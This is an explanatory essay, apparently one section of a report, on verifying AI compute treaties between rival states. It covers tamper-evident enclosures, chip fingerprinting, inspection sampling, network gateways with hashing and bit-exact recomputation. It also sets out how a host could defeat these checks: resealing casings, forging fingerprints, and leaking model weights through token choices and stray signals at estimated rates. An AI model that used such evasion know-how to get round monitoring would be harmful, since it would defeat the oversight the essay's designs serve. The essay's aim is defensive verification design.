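Permanently disabling chips is harder to arrange when the host makes the accelerators. A charged capacitor that sends a destructive surge into the chip could be added to existing hardware. Manufacturers could also build in antifuses, tiny connections that close permanently when a high voltage reaches them. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) proposes thousands of independent security blocks throughout the accelerator, so that defeating a few would not be enough. Each would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up at most 0.5 per cent of the transistors on a chip like Nvidia's H100. But antifuses and security blocks are part of the accelerator, and a host could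 make accelerators on which they had no effect. The inspector would then again have to examine a secret design with billions of transistors.

### A weapon inside the data centre

The host has a strong objection to any casing that can destroy its contents, because anyone who can imitate an attack can trigger the destruction. Sensors that react to heat would also react to a cooling failure. A saboteur could find the triggering temperature in the published design, cut off the cooling to a hall of 20,000 accelerators, and destroy $600 million of hardware without touching it. Ordinary accelerators would probably shut down and restart later.

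This danger remains even when the host builds the enclosures itself. Doing so gives the host some protection against a hidden trigger in the hardware, but none against a rival who sets off the agreed sensors from outside. The false-trigger table also assumes that accidents are independent, but one power surge could affect a whole building.

The destruction can be hazardous. The conference talk *Thwarting Key Extraction and Supply Chain attacks by Detonating GPUs* (Mehmet, 2025) reported tests that physically destroyed graphics processors. The tests needed government permits and licensed supervision. Operators would need trained staff, safe containment and rules for disposal.

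The designers could require two different kinds of sensor to agree before the casing does permanent damage. This would prevent some accidental damage, but an attacker would then have to fool only one of the sensors. The designers could not safely give the host an override, because the host is the attacker the casing is supposed to stop.

A saboteur could do much less harm by making modules erase their keys than by making them destroy chips. But under a treaty that requires parties to switch off chips nobody can verify, erasing the keys in 20,000 modules would still shut down the hall until inspectors restored them. A grace period would reduce the disruption but give the host some unmonitored time. For a host-built module that only verifies, a tamper-evident casing with key erasure seems the best compromise. An inspector who insisted on destruction would be asking the host to accept a large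 new risk for a mechanism that the host might be able to leave out of its own chips.

### Registries, visits and logs

Evidence of tampering is useful only if somebody looks for it. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to be perfectly tamper-proof, so they propose a registry that records who owns each device and ideally where it is. Inspectors would use it to choose modules at random, then visit to check that the owner still has them and that nobody has opened them. The registry would also show which state was responsible for a suspicious device. Aarne and Petrie could imagine doing without a registry only if the modules were perfectly tamper-proof and could block every violation, and if chips without modules were not a concern.

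Inspecting a casing does not damage the module, so inspectors can check far more modules in service than they could take apart at the factory. Suppose a team spends 15 minutes on each module and examines 32 a day. If the host had opened 1,000 modules, the sampling formula for finished chips gives about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one by checking 300, which would take the team less than two weeks. If the host had opened only ten, inspectors would have to check 25,900 modules for the same chance. That would take one team about 810 days; three or four teams could do it in a year, whereas chip laboratories would need decades to image as many.

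This estimate assumes that the inspectors recognise every opened casing, which past experience with seals makes doubtful. Around 2002, Roger Johnston's team at Los Alamos reported on about 200 kinds of seal and found that a practised person could defeat them with simple tools. A host that can make its own enclosures might be able to move the chips to a new casing instead of repairing the damaged one, unless each casing had irregularities that the inspectors had measured and recorded beforehand. The host could also replace opened modules before the inspectors reached them, so visits should be unannounced and the inspectors should choose which modules to check on arrival.

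Aarne and Petrie propose that modules record when they are switched on and off, and that owners be asked to explain any gaps. This would make it harder to secretly remove a module for a few days. A gap in the "all OK" signals sent to the inspector would be better evidence, because a host that gained control of the module could rewrite its log but not the signals the inspector had already received.

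They also suggest having a trusted party install tamper-resistant cameras to cover more modules than inspectors can visit. The cameras must not reveal anything about the computations. They are also electronic devices in the host's building, so the inspector would have to make sure that the host had not replaced the live picture with a recording.

### Identifying accelerators by fingerprint

An inspector has to confirm that the accelerator in the rack is the one listed in the registry. A signing key can't prove this if the host has copied the key to another device. Tee and Happel (2026), in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, propose identifying the chip by small manufacturing differences instead. *DRAWNAPART* (2022) had already used such differences to tell apart nominally identical graphics processors through a web browser, by measuring small variations in the speed of their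 processing units.

In Tee and Happel's program, many of a chip's processing units race to add one to the same counter. Each records the number it finds there, which shows its place in the order. This order differs from chip to chip, so it serves as a fingerprint. A number called a seed determines which threads take part and how long each waits, so a new seed produces a new fingerprint. The inspector would record fingerprints for many secret seeds before the chips went into service, then use each seed only once so that the host could not replay an old fingerprint.

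The program was run on 24 Nvidia H200 accelerators, ten times with each of two seeds, for a total of 480 runs. Eight of every ten runs served as the record, and the other two were compared with it. A single test run identified the right accelerator 98.8 per cent of the time. Taking the better match of two test runs identified it every time, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 98.5 to 100 per cent.

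This is a promising result from a very small test. If accuracy were at the bottom of that interval, an inspector checking 100,000 accelerators would misidentify 1,500 honest ones, and accuracy might fall further with so many similar chips to tell apart. Tee and Happel had not yet established whether fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel. They also had not ruled out that an attacker could simulate a chip well enough to forge its fingerprint.

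Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, which makes it hard for the inspector to also use the response time to check where the chip is. Moving an accelerator 1,000 kilometres further away adds only about 7 milliseconds to a signal's round trip at the speed of light. A host could hide the move by making the program run 0.25 per cent faster. An inspector standing next to the rack would not have this problem.

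In the running case, the host also builds the accelerators, so it could add hidden memory that saves the seeds and answers during registration, then use them to imitate the chip later. Even if the host did not do this, a correct fingerprint would show only that the accelerator was the registered one, not whether somebody had opened the casing and altered the guarantee processor beside it.

### Guards or samples

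Cankaya doubts that any of this will be enough without physical security, and considers full protection against a highly capable attacker whose methods are unknown unlikely in the near future, "if ever". Cankaya's system would therefore continuously monitor the perimeter, everyone who enters and the devices they touch. Sensors would detect suspicious radio or sound signals and send the inspector only an alarm. Guards would come from diverse backgrounds. Inspectors would also check random samples of seals.

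Petrie and Aarne give sampling a larger role. They acknowledge that some older seals can apparently be broken, but expect it would be hard to hide doing this to a large fraction of a data centre's accelerators. They don't reject guarding, since they mention round-the-clock video, and Aarne and Petrie want both cameras and visits. The disagreement is mainly about how much the inspector can rely on an enclosure when nobody is watching it.

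Sampling is more promising against hidden training on thousands of accelerators, as long as tampering leaves a mark that the inspector can see. The host would have to open and reseal thousands of modules without leaving a visible mistake on any in the sample. But a larger sample will not help if the host has secretly found a way to reseal modules without a visible mark, just as it would not help against an undetectable change to a chip. Guards and cameras give the inspector a separate chance to notice the work, which might involve carrying thousands of modules to a laboratory or bringing ion-beam machines into the data centre. Guards might still miss one technician stealing a model through one module.

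Guarding also takes fewer people than the number of modules suggests, because guards watch doors and halls instead of individual casings. Staffing one post day and night takes about five people, so four posts at each of ten sites would need about 200. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), which sets out how to protect AI models, combines guarded entrances, shielded rooms and shielded racks with security features on the chips. But those guards would work for the building's owner, while the inspector needs guards who watch the owner. A host may be reluctant to let a rival's staff stand beside its most valuable computers.

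A guarded site can use a simpler enclosure. A forum post, *Anti Tempering in a data center you control provides very different tradeoffs*, argues that an enclosure in a well-guarded building doesn't have to work perfectly and can be designed to open for repairs, as long as somebody notices a breach. The post assumes that the defender controls the building, but the host could expel the inspector's guards at any time. In an agreement based on verification, expelling them would itself be a warning. If the agreement relied on the modules to enforce its rules, the enclosures would then have to resist tampering without guards.

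## Building a system that needs no jointly trusted chip

Cankaya would largely give up on getting the inspector to trust a module that the host built, which has been the goal so far. Instead, each state would rely on its own devices while it checks the other's.

### The case against a shared chip

Before trusting a chip, both states would need proof that it contains nothing hidden, which is hard to get because attackers are inventive. Cankaya gives the example of a trojan made by altering only the chip's dopants. One reader of Cankaya's draft replied that tests on the chip's random numbers would expose that trojan. That may be true, but the inspector would have to think of the right test for every possible trojan, because the host could use any trojan the inspector missed.

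Even with a secure processor, a device is only secure if the parts around the processor are too. A device that reads an optical cable, for example, needs a signal processor to turn changes in brightness into bits, and an attacker could tamper with that part instead. Cankaya notes that security agencies need years and expensive infrastructure to secure such parts, even for their own use.

Time and cost are also reasons to avoid a new chip. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect custom verification chips to take six to ten years. Cankaya wants equipment that states could add to existing accelerators within weeks or months, using parts already on sale. It should cost less than 10 per cent as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1 per cent.

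Aarne and Petrie are far more optimistic about the chip. They expect observers, random routing, outside testers and destructive samples to make it extremely difficult to corrupt even a few chips. Cankaya also relies on layers of defence, and both proposals assume that the host wants to avoid detection. But Aarne and Petrie's layers all protect the same device, so a change that no examination can detect may get past most of them. In Cankaya's system, a host that made such a change to its own chips would gain little, because the inspector would not rely on those chips. When the host owns the foundry, Cankaya's argument seems stronger, although the system depends heavily on guards, walls and cables.

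### Dividing the module between rival blocs

Some designs keep the module but divide its parts between the two blocs. A module could have two guarantee processors, one from each bloc, that observe the same data and must produce the same report. If the host's processor had a hidden switch that made it undercount, its report would not match the other processor's.

This protection is weaker if both processors use the same published circuit and firmware, because both would then have the same flaws. Two teams could avoid this by independently developing their own versions from the same specification, but the states would lose some of the savings from a joint design. Aircraft, railways and spacecraft already use redundant computers that check each other's results, though Cankaya points out that these were designed mostly to handle faults, not sabotage.

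The system also needs a circuit to compare the two reports. If the host built it, it could let a false report through, and if the inspector built it, it could leak secrets that the inspector's processor had read. But the circuit can be very simple. Checking two hashes one bit at a time takes a gate that detects a difference and a memory cell that records it. Together these need a few dozen transistors, compared with 4,237 in the 6502 processor in the Princeton warhead detector. Engineers could build the comparator from separate transistors that both states can see and test.

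Both states would still have to trust the wiring that gives the two processors the same data, as well as their clock and power supply. A processor could also reveal one bit of information by deliberately giving a wrong answer, because the mismatch would stop the report. The states would therefore need to agree on how many unexplained mismatches to tolerate. Either state could also stop all reports by making its own processor fail.

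A more ambitious design uses a small trusted circuit to check a large untrusted processor. Cankaya cites TrustGuard, a research prototype in which a "sentry" repeats the processor's arithmetic before letting any result out. The sentry's circuit description is 3,543 lines long, which Cankaya thinks is short enough to verify by formal proof. But TrustGuard depends on everyone trusting the sentry, so two rivals would each need their own.

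The blocs could also exchange enclosures, an idea that Aarne and Petrie find more promising than exchanging processors. The inspector's bloc would make the casings for the host's accelerators, so the state most likely to attack a casing would not be the one that built it. The host would worry about a hidden transmitter or a destructive trigger inside. Nested enclosures could ease the worry about transmitters. The inspector's casing would keep the host out, and the host's shielding around it would block outgoing signals. But both layers would have to let out the heat of a 1,200-watt accelerator, and visiting inspectors would have to open the outer layer to see the inner one. Shielding would not protect against a destructive trigger, so the host would probably insist on a casing that can do nothing more destructive than erase keys.

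### Fingerprinting the traffic

Cankaya and colleagues do without a module on each accelerator. They put a gateway on the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world, and use a network tap to fingerprint everything that passes through. One gateway might serve a few hundred accelerators. At 400 each, the running case would need 250 gateways instead of 100,000 modules. The design works as follows:

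1. The host isolates a group of accelerators so that the gateway is their only connection to the outside. Guards and inspectors check that there is no other.
2. Networks send data in small packets, each with a header that says where it is going. A device called an active warden overwrites any part of the header that could carry a hidden message. Some of these values have to be unpredictable, so the two states generate them jointly, by committing to secret numbers before revealing them. Both can watch the warden's output to check that it uses the right values.
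3. The warden releases the packets on a fixed schedule, which makes it much harder to send a message through their timing.
4. The inspector's processor calculates a hash of the contents of each group of packets and sends it out through an optical fibre.
5. A splitter on the fibre gives the host a copy. The host calculates the hash from its own record of the traffic and checks that the inspector's device sent nothing else.
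6. The host's equipment receives the hash and transmits it afresh, which removes any signal hidden in the light itself. A second splitter lets the inspector's device confirm that the host did not change the hash.
7. The inspector stores the hashes, and the host stores the traffic.
8. Later, the inspector picks some hashes at random, and the host has to produce the matching data and show which computation they came from.

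Neither state has to trust the other's processor. The inspector's processor can read the host's traffic, which would normally make it unacceptable in the host's building. The host can tolerate it because the device has only one way to communicate, and the host sees everything it sends.

A hash does not reveal the data behind it, but the inspector might find the data by hashing guesses and checking for a match. A language model's output consists of tokens, which are words or parts of words, typically from a vocabulary of about 200,000. If each hash covered one token, the inspector could try them all. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could try about 5 × 10^20 possibilities in a month, enough to find any meaningful sequence of up to about seven tokens. They recommend sending at least ten tokens at a time or calculating each hash over many packets.

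### Recomputing the samples

Cankaya proposes doing the recomputation in a sealed room inside the host's data centre, so that no confidential data has to leave. The room would contain at least three small computer clusters, including one trusted by the host, one by the inspector and one by a third party. Splitters would give every cluster the same data. Each cluster would check the data against the hash, repeat the computation and decide whether it complied with the agreement. A verdict would leave the room only if all the clusters agreed. The host could block a damaging verdict by making its own cluster disagree, but the disagreement would start an investigation. The host could not get a violation reported as compliant without corrupting the other clusters too.

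The clusters can use accelerators that nobody trusts. A small trusted device gives the accelerator the inputs but not the host's claimed result, then compares that result with the accelerator's output itself, so a rigged accelerator cannot just return the expected answer. This would help an inspector who has no advanced foundry, though repeating some samples on another manufacturer's chips would be wise in case the host's accelerators all make the same deliberate error. The inspector would still have to make the small device domestically, because under Cankaya's proposal each state distrusts any digital chip it did not make itself, even after inspection.

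*Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* proposes a similar system, with three ways to keep the data confidential. The host could recompute the samples inside an enclosure that the inspector controls, or the inspector could recompute them inside one that the host controls. The third way is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets the host prove cryptographically that it did a computation correctly without revealing the data.

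Zero-knowledge proofs would remove the need for the sealed room, but they take a lot of computing. In an experiment that Cankaya cites, one Nvidia A100 took 803 seconds to prove a single pass of a 13-billion-parameter model over 2,048 tokens. At that rate, 28 A100s could produce about 3,000 proofs a day, enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching a host that had falsified one record in 1,000. But leading models are much larger, and these proofs use whole-number arithmetic, which does not exactly reproduce the rounding on AI chips.

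### Why a splitter is easier to inspect than a chip

The parts that both states still have to trust are mostly glass. The simplest splitter is two optical fibres with their cores fused together, so that part of the light in one crosses into the other. It has no transistors, memory or firmware, so it cannot recognise a pattern of data and change its behaviour. An inspector can measure how much light comes out of each end and examine the joint under a microscope. Examining a 25-square-millimetre chip in a comparable way would take an electron microscope 39 days for the layer of cells alone.

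Splitters are also easy to replace, and Cankaya suggests making them quick to swap so that either state can demand one at any moment and take it to a laboratory. The other shared parts are similar. For example, an optical isolator lets light through in only one direction, and a splitter on each side would reveal any signal going the wrong way.

Each state still needs a digital receiver to read the light, but it can use its own. The splitter weakens the signal because it divides the light between two fibres. This is a practical problem for the fastest links inside data centres, and Cankaya says nobody has yet settled whether passive splitters work on them under realistic conditions.

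### How much output stays unexplained

The host can still run a secret computation, but the gateway is meant to make the results hard to get out by requiring the host to explain all outgoing data. If the host secretly trained a forbidden model and used it to answer customers, the answers would not match a recomputation with the declared model.

Small differences could still hide a message. A token can hide nothing if recomputation shows that it was the only one possible, but if two were equally plausible, the choice between them could carry one bit. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) studies how much of a model an attacker could hide in the model's answers when they are checked by recomputation. For one mid-sized model, its method limited the attacker to less than 0.5 per cent of the theoretical maximum. Cankaya and colleagues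 convert this to about 0.1 bits per token, equivalent to one free choice between two options every ten tokens.

That is still a lot for a large data centre. The table shows how long it would take to leak the 810 gigabytes of weights from the earlier example at that rate, using Cankaya and colleagues' assumption that each accelerator produces 2,000 tokens per second.

| Unexplained output | Rate | Time to leak 810 gigabytes |
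|---|---|---|
| Any token at all, with no recomputation | 3.4 gigabits per second | 32 minutes |
| Answers checked by approximate recomputation | 20 megabits per second | almost 4 days |
| Stray radio and power-line signals, if held to 1 kilobit per second | 1 kilobit per second | about 205 years |
| Unexplained interruptions that look like hardware failures | about 600 bits per day | about 30 million years |

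The first two rows assume that every accelerator answers customers at full speed and that the host controls every answer, so real leaks would be slower. Even so, approximate recomputation would not keep a model inside the building for long. If exact recomputation could stop these leaks, the gateways would deal with model theft, the violation that module sampling handles worst, because a stolen model would have to cross a boundary with only a few hundred gateways.

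The slower channels still matter when the secret is short. A few hundred bits a day could carry the answer to an important question, even if the model that produced it never left. Cankaya and colleagues conclude that the inspector needs a separate check on how busy the accelerators are. Their design does not limit hidden messages coming in, because customers can send the model almost anything.

### Recomputing to the last bit

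Recomputation is an imperfect check because AI chips round after almost every sum, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and occasionally a different token. Engineers have tended to treat these differences as random noise, which would let a cheating host excuse small mismatches.

Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, found that most of them are not random. When the type of chip, the software, the model and the batch size (the number of requests processed together) stayed the same, repeated runs gave bit-for-bit identical results. In one test, seven Nvidia products each ran the same 1,134-token prompt ten times. Each product gave the same result every time, and products built around the same chip design, such as the H100 and H200, matched each other. The exceptions in other tests came from a few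 programs for compressed models, in which parallel calculations add to the same total in no fixed order.

Cankaya then wrote a program that runs on an ordinary processor and imitates how several Nvidia chips round numbers. In one attention block, a main building block of a language model, it correctly predicted all 71 million intermediate values for a 4,000-token text. It also matched the other main type of block on four kinds of accelerator. Mismatches remained only on the H100 with very short texts, where Nvidia's software sometimes uses a secret program. At 100 tokens, Cankaya's program mispredicted about 38 per cent of the values in one step.

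An inspector therefore doesn't need to use or trust the host's accelerators, provided that the host records the type of chip, the exact weights, how it divided the work between chips, the software versions and the batch size. Only the batch size changes from moment to moment. The rounding can also reveal a false record, because if the host secretly added requests to a batch, the rounding of the declared ones would often change. But this check works only when the recomputation is exact. When Cankaya replayed results on a different generation of chip without imitating the original, the differences between the chips obscured the effects of changes in batch size.

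Checking seems to need little hardware. Checking 3,200 requests a day would give a 96 per cent chance of catching a host that had falsified one record in 1,000, however many requests it handled. For a model that uses 100 billion parameters per token, Cankaya estimates that this would take about three server processors, or at least 30 if they also had to imitate the rounding. Checking ten times as many texts, each about 17 times as long, could take thousands of processors.

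A commenter on Cankaya's system proposal doubted that exact replay could work outside the laboratory, because it requires every program and library to behave predictably and any update could break it. The commenter expected the burden to push serious work onto unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that predictable results are already normal in common software for running models, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek had made its V4 model's inference fully predictable. The commenter accepted this for running models but not for training them.

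Training is the larger gap, and it matters a great deal in the running case, where the main fear is a hidden training run. Cankaya's experiments did not cover training. Some common training programs use the racing additions that make results unpredictable. Predictable alternatives exist, and Cankaya says leading developers already prefer them, but nobody has shown the same bit-for-bit check on a large training run.

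### Storage, buildings and missing evidence

The host has to keep its traffic for as long as the inspector might ask for it. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a host with 100,000 accelerators working at full speed would have to store 1,260 petabytes a year. This would take about 45,000 hard drives costing €22.5 million, less than 1 per cent of the cost of the accelerators. The inspector would need another 200 petabytes to store hashes of every packet, or 2 petabytes if it hashed packets in groups of 100. These estimates are deliberately high because they assume that each token travels in its own packet with about 200 bytes of overhead. Privacy may be a bigger problem than cost, because the host would be keeping a year of its customers' conversations. Baker and colleagues raise the same concern but think there are several ways to reduce it.

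Physical security is a bigger problem. The design fails if the accelerators have another way to communicate, and Cankaya and colleagues leave that problem to others. Cankaya considers it much more realistic to hold stray signals below a few kilobits per second than to eliminate them, and suggests filters on power lines and devices that drown out radio signals with noise. The sealed room needs stricter protection because it contains the inspector's programmable computers alongside the host's secrets, and a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room might hold only three racks, which would make it much easier to guard than a data centre.

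Traffic between data centres is harder to handle. A training run spread over several sites would send enormous amounts of data between them, over long cables that are hard to guard. When a reader asked whether the system would have to forbid such runs, Cankaya answered that it could treat each site as a separate unit and record random samples of the traffic between them, and that larger data centres would probably make these runs unnecessary. The claim about larger data centres is a forecast, and a host could spread its training over several sites precisely because the traffic between them is harder to handle.

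Taps also give coarser evidence about the hardware than a module would. A module with an interlock can report on one accelerator, but a tap at a gateway records only what enters and leaves a whole group. Taps on the links inside the group would reveal more, but those links carry far more data, and Cankaya expects that inspectors could only sample it. A tap also cannot stop a forbidden computation, but it records the actual questions and answers, which are better evidence of a forbidden use than a count of operations. Cankaya thinks such counts are not enough to catch covert development or use.

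The inspector could fill part of the gap by checking that the declared work accounts for all of the host's computing capacity. Baker and colleagues warn that a host might exaggerate how much computing its declared work took, to hide other work. A power meter offers a partly independent check. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (2026) derives an upper limit on the hidden computation that a given power reading allows, and examines how other evidence could supplement the reading.

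Another check is to fill the accelerators' memory with random data and then demand pieces of it back, which shows that there was no room left for a hidden model. *Memory Wipes*, from the engineering company Amodo Design, estimates that this would take about 24 hours on a GB200, a recent Nvidia system, mostly because writing to disks is slow, or about 43 minutes without the disks. Neither test would fill memory that the host had secretly built into its accelerators.

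Some critics questioned what happens after the system raises an alarm. Cankaya would use AI programs to judge whether a sampled conversation served a forbidden purpose, and these programs will sometimes be wrong. If they raise many false alarms, inspectors may learn to ignore them, and a host's real violations could go unnoticed. Cankaya wants the parties to agree on an investigation, which would have to settle such cases, but the proposal does not specify how. This objection seems right, though it applies less to exact recomputation, where a result either matches or does not.

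Another reader pointed out that the states would still need a trusted way to track chips, since taps reveal nothing about a data centre the inspector doesn't know about. Cankaya agreed that this was very important but called it a mostly political problem outside the proposal. A system based on modules would also need a trusted way to track chips.

### What engineers had built by late 2026

The gateway was still a concept when Cankaya and colleagues described it in April 2026, and nobody seems to have publicly demonstrated a complete one by December. Their simulation, written in Python, handled about 39 megabits per second. A typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits per second, over 2,500 times as much. They expected that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration device in a few months, and that its parts would cost less than the engineers' time.

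Most of the components already exist. Deutsche Börse, the German stock exchange operator, uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. In 2020, researchers built an active warden from a programmable network switch and ran it at 100 gigabits per second. But Cankaya wants a warden with its logic fixed in an FPGA, which is harder to tamper with, and says nobody has made one. The proposal also leaves open how to install the taps securely and how to power them.

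Amodo Design has compared the available kinds of tap and is testing whether splitters work on the fastest links. Its status report on the field, *Verification SitRep*, rates testing against determined attackers as one of the least developed areas, according to Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe*. Lucid, which sells verification technology, plans an 18-month project in which one team builds a system and another tries to break it. The system is meant to detect accelerators that move without permission and network traffic above an approved limit, and to estimate from an H100's power use how much computing it does, to within 10 per cent. These goals are much easier than explaining every bit that leaves a data centre.
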